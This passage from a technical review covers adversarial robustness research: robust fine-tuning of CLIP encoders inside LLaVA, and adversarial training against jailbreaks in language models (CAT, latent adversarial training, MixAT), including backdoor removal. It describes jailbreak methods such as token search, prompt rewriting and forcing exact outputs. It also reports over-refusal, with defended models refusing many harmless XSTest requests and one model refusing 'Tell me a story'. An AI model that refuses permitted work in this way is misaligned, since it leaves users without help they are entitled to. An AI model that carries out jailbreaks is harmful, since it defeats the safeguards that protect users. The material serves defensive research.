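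Lower accuracy explains part of this decline, because some detectors wrongly flag misclassified familiar images as unfamiliar. The simplest detector, which uses the probability of the predicted class, had an average AUROC of 90.72% when separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but only 67.70% when the familiar images were misclassified. If these two figures stayed the same while accuracy fell from 75.90% to 56.15%, the detector's overall AUROC would drop from about 85% to 81%. That is much less than the average fall of 14 points across all detectors, most of which should depend less on accuracy than this one.

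Adversarial training must therefore also change the scores or representations in ways that make detection harder. Krumpl and colleagues note that it compresses the differences between class scores, which gives detectors based on confidence less information to use. They retuned the adjustable detectors for the networks, so badly chosen settings are an unlikely cause. The link between accuracy and detection was weaker for detectors that measure distances between representations, such as the distance to the nearest training images.

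## Tests on pretrained image encoders and language models

The networks discussed so far mostly had a fixed list of classes, and PGD used the correct class to compute the loss. Many current systems are built around a general encoder, whose output feeds other models and tasks that its trainers did not choose. Making such an encoder robust requires a loss that does not depend on one list of labels.

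### From class labels to embeddings

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions, has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Both map their inputs to vectors, called embeddings, in the same space, and training brings each image's embedding close to its caption's. To classify an image, a user embeds a phrase such as "A photo of a frog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the new classes.

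Standard adversarial training destroys this ability, which *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes to a loss of alignment between images and text. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore kept the text embeddings in the training loss. Let fₖ(x) be the cosine similarity between φ(x) and the embedding of the phrase for class k. For an image x with label y, their method, TeCoA, minimises

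max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log[exp(f_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(z))].

This is the usual min-max objective with cross-entropy loss, except that fixed text embeddings replace the final layer's weights. Mao and colleagues report that robustness improved over the original CLIP by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only against the phrases for ImageNet's classes, so image embeddings can shift relative to all other text. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the length of an embedding. If training doubled the length of one image's embedding and halved another's, the loss would stay the same, but a language model that uses the raw embeddings would receive different inputs.

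Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖₂².

PGD moves the attacked image's embedding away from the original encoder's clean embedding, and training reduces that distance. The clean image is also in the perturbation ball, so the loss limits how far its embedding can drift. If the largest distance for an image falls to d, its clean and attacked embeddings are both within d of the original clean embedding, and so within 2d of each other.

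When training begins, φ and φ_org are identical, so both the distance and its gradient are zero at the clean image. PGD would never move from there, so FARE needs a random start.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that small changes to an embedding preserve zero-shot classification. If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1. FARE's loss trains the encoder to match CLIP's original embeddings, so it encourages stability but not better separation between classes.

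### Results inside vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP by both methods for two passes through ImageNet, using ten-step PGD at ε = 2 or ε = 4. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a system that feeds CLIP's output to a language model, without retraining the rest of the system.

The table gives results for captioning images and answering questions about them. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100.

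| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attack at 2 | Captions, attack at 4 | Questions, clean | Questions, attack at 2 | Questions, attack at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, ε = 2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, ε = 2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, ε = 4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
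| FARE, ε = 4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE preserves more clean performance than TeCoA when both are trained with the same perturbation size. Encoders trained at 4/255 do better against the weaker attack than those trained at 2/255. Sridhar and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 classifiers.

These attacks maximised the language model's loss, which neither method used in training. FARE was trained only against attacks on the distance between embeddings, so its robustness carried over to a new objective. This is evidence of a more stable representation, since the language model receives the image only through the encoder. But the stability is limited, because an attack at ε = 4 still lowers the best caption score by 60%.

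In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence exactly, using up to 10,000 steps per image. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at ε = 2. With either encoder trained at ε = 4, none succeeded even at ε = 4.

Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on clean images. Across 13 datasets, mean accuracy was 73.1% for the original CLIP, 61.1% for FARE at ε = 4 and 54.2% for TeCoA at the same strength. On satellite images, FARE lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below TeCoA's 22.5%. Evidently, fine-tuning a model to preserve its embeddings of ImageNet photographs does not protect its embeddings of very different images.

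Under attack at ε = 4, FARE's average of 32.4% is slightly above TeCoA's 31.9%, but the lead depends on one two-class dataset of tissue images. FARE scores about 50% there with or without an attack, as would a classifier that always gave the same answer. Without that dataset, both averages are about 31%.

### Successors to FARE

Later work questions whether brief fine-tuning is enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP-style model adversarially from scratch on about a billion web images. Its encoder, ΔCLIP, learned to match attacked images with their captions, using two to four PGD steps. These are zero-shot accuracies, except that TeCoA and FARE trained on ImageNet images:

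| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, ε = 4 | Sketches, clean | Sketches, ε = 4 | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 61.0% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA, ε = 4 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE, ε = 4 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.7% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, ΔCLIP loses far less clean accuracy than the fine-tuned models, and it is better than the original CLIP on sketches. But it is a larger network, trained on different data with synthetic captions and an additional captioning loss. The comparison includes no standard network trained the same way, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improved the features for sketches. It does show that a robust encoder can keep more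 general ability than the TeCoA and FARE results suggested.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that requiring an encoder to stay close to CLIP's embeddings limits its robustness. They first tested which robust encoders contain similar information to CLIP by training a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's. Large encoders trained adversarially on images with text kept strong zero-shot performance after this mapping. Encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse, so the breadth of the training data matters as well as the attack.

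They then trained LLaVA with the large encoders, as *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had done. Under strong attacks, the resulting models scored on average 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning and 11.7 percentage points higher on question answering than models with encoders held close to CLIP. The encoders also differed in size and training data, so dropping the constraint may not explain all of the gains.

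With a robust encoder, adversarial training of the projection layer and language model added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points, but with the standard CLIP encoder it lowered both clean and robust performance. Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training of LLaVA failed completely with the original CLIP. If the encoder's output changes drastically under attack, the language model probably receives too little reliable information to learn from.

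Other researchers still prefer fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces ImageNet labels with captions from the web. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the text encoder to set how far each image's embedding may move. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust too.

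### Why text needs a different attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel from 100 to 102, but there is no slightly changed version of a token, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct interpolation between tokens meaningless. An attacker has to replace or add whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

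Attackers of language models also have a different aim, which is to get harmful answers from models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks rephrase the request, and others add tokens found by automated search. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, trained models on the results of such searches, but a single search took 2,570 passes through the model.

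Continuous adversarial training avoids the search. The model converts each token to an embedding vector before processing it, and PGD can change these vectors gradually. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, limited the L2 length of the change to each token's vector to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Their method, CAT, uses ten steps in the direction of the gradient's signs to make a harmful answer more likely. It then minimises

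−log p(safe answer | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | ordinary prompt).

Without the last term, the model could lower its loss by refusing every prompt, much as small image networks learned to give every image the same label. A variant called CAPO instead penalises changes from the original model's behaviour. R2D2's full training took 299 times as many passes as CAPO's.

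The perturbed vectors generally match no real tokens, so whether training on them protects against actual prompts has to be tested. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT and CAPO improved robustness to several kinds of jailbreak, while the same fine-tuning without perturbations did not. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under token search. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only four models, so it is weak evidence that the relation holds generally. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved that training on embedding perturbations can protect against token attacks, but only for a simplified linear transformer that performs regression.

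Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied PGD at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own L2 limit. On Llama3-8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with the same training plus embedding and latent perturbations. Adding the perturbations reduced the success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% for an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, and from 3.9% to 0.9% for token search. It also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

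### Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations

An L2 ball around one prompt's embeddings may not include other ways of wording the same request. *MIXAT* (2025) addresses this by first paraphrasing a harmful request and then perturbing the paraphrase's embeddings. Its set of allowed inputs is

{x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

By default, half the training batches start from paraphrases and the other half from the original requests. The loss has the same three parts as CAT's.

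The researchers tested the resulting models on 40 harmful requests, using direct requests, several kinds of rephrasing and token search. They counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded, much as AutoAttack does for images. The table compares each original model with its MixAT version. MT-Bench scores open-ended answers, and XSTest measures how many of 250 harmless requests a model answers.

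| Model | Requests broken | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% → 15.0% | 56.2% → 55.8% | 61.4 → 54.3 | 98.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% → 25.0% | 60.8% → 59.1% | 73.3 → 55.6 | 98.0% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 15.0% | 77.7% → 75.6% | 85.3 → 62.3 | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 7.5% | 81.1% → 80.7% | 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8% → 47.2% |

For CAT models retrained by the same researchers, the share of broken requests was 67.5% to 92.5%. MixAT's advantage is large, even though each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. But the abstract's claim of a rate below 20% does not hold for Llama3-8B.

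MixAT is also inexpensive to train, at about $11 on Zephyr-7B, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. CAT cost more because it ran for 760 steps while MixAT ran for 300, although each MixAT step took longer. Adding token-search examples to a tenth of the training mix halved the share of broken requests on Zephyr-7B to 7.5%, but training took almost eight times as long.

As with images, training works better when the attacks are recomputed as the model changes. Generating all the adversarial examples in advance from the original model raised the share of broken requests on Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%.

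*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on CAT and CAPO by giving more weight to the adversarial examples that are hardest for the model.

### Better representations or learned refusals

MixAT also improves robustness to attacks not used in training. On Zephyr-7B, two automated rewriting attacks succeeded on none of the 40 requests, and token search succeeded on 12.5%. With training on paraphrases alone, token search succeeded on 55%, so adding embedding perturbations helped against token search even though it is a different kind of attack.

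This could mean that the model recognises harmful requests more reliably or that it refuses more of everything. XSTest results considerably support the second explanation, because three of the four MixAT models refuse more than half of its requests, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. MMLU scores hardly reflect this, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Llama3-8B answered 84.4% of XSTest requests after paraphrase training alone, compared with 48.4% after CAT, so perturbing the embeddings may spread refusal to harmless requests with similar wording.

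Xhonneux and colleagues found a clearer example of a superficial cue. A model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely. Its responses to harmful requests were just as inconsistent. The model had apparently learned to react to grammar from the commands in its training data. Their own models also showed this weakness, so resistance to jailbreaks is not good evidence that a model represents harmfulness itself more clearly.

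Attack success rates also vary between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that a rewriting attack succeeded on 40% of requests to Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and 10% with CAT. *MIXAT* reports the opposite ranking for the published models under the same kind of attack, with success rates of 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT.

Tests that do not depend on jailbreak prompts give better evidence of internal change. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training, to remove backdoors (harmful behaviours activated by a hidden trigger) without knowing the trigger. They also used it to remove unwanted knowledge, and the resulting models needed more examples to relearn it. Both results suggest that the method can weaken a behaviour itself, not only the response to familiar prompts. The change was incomplete, because they could still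 jailbreak their most robust Llama3-8B models by experimenting manually.
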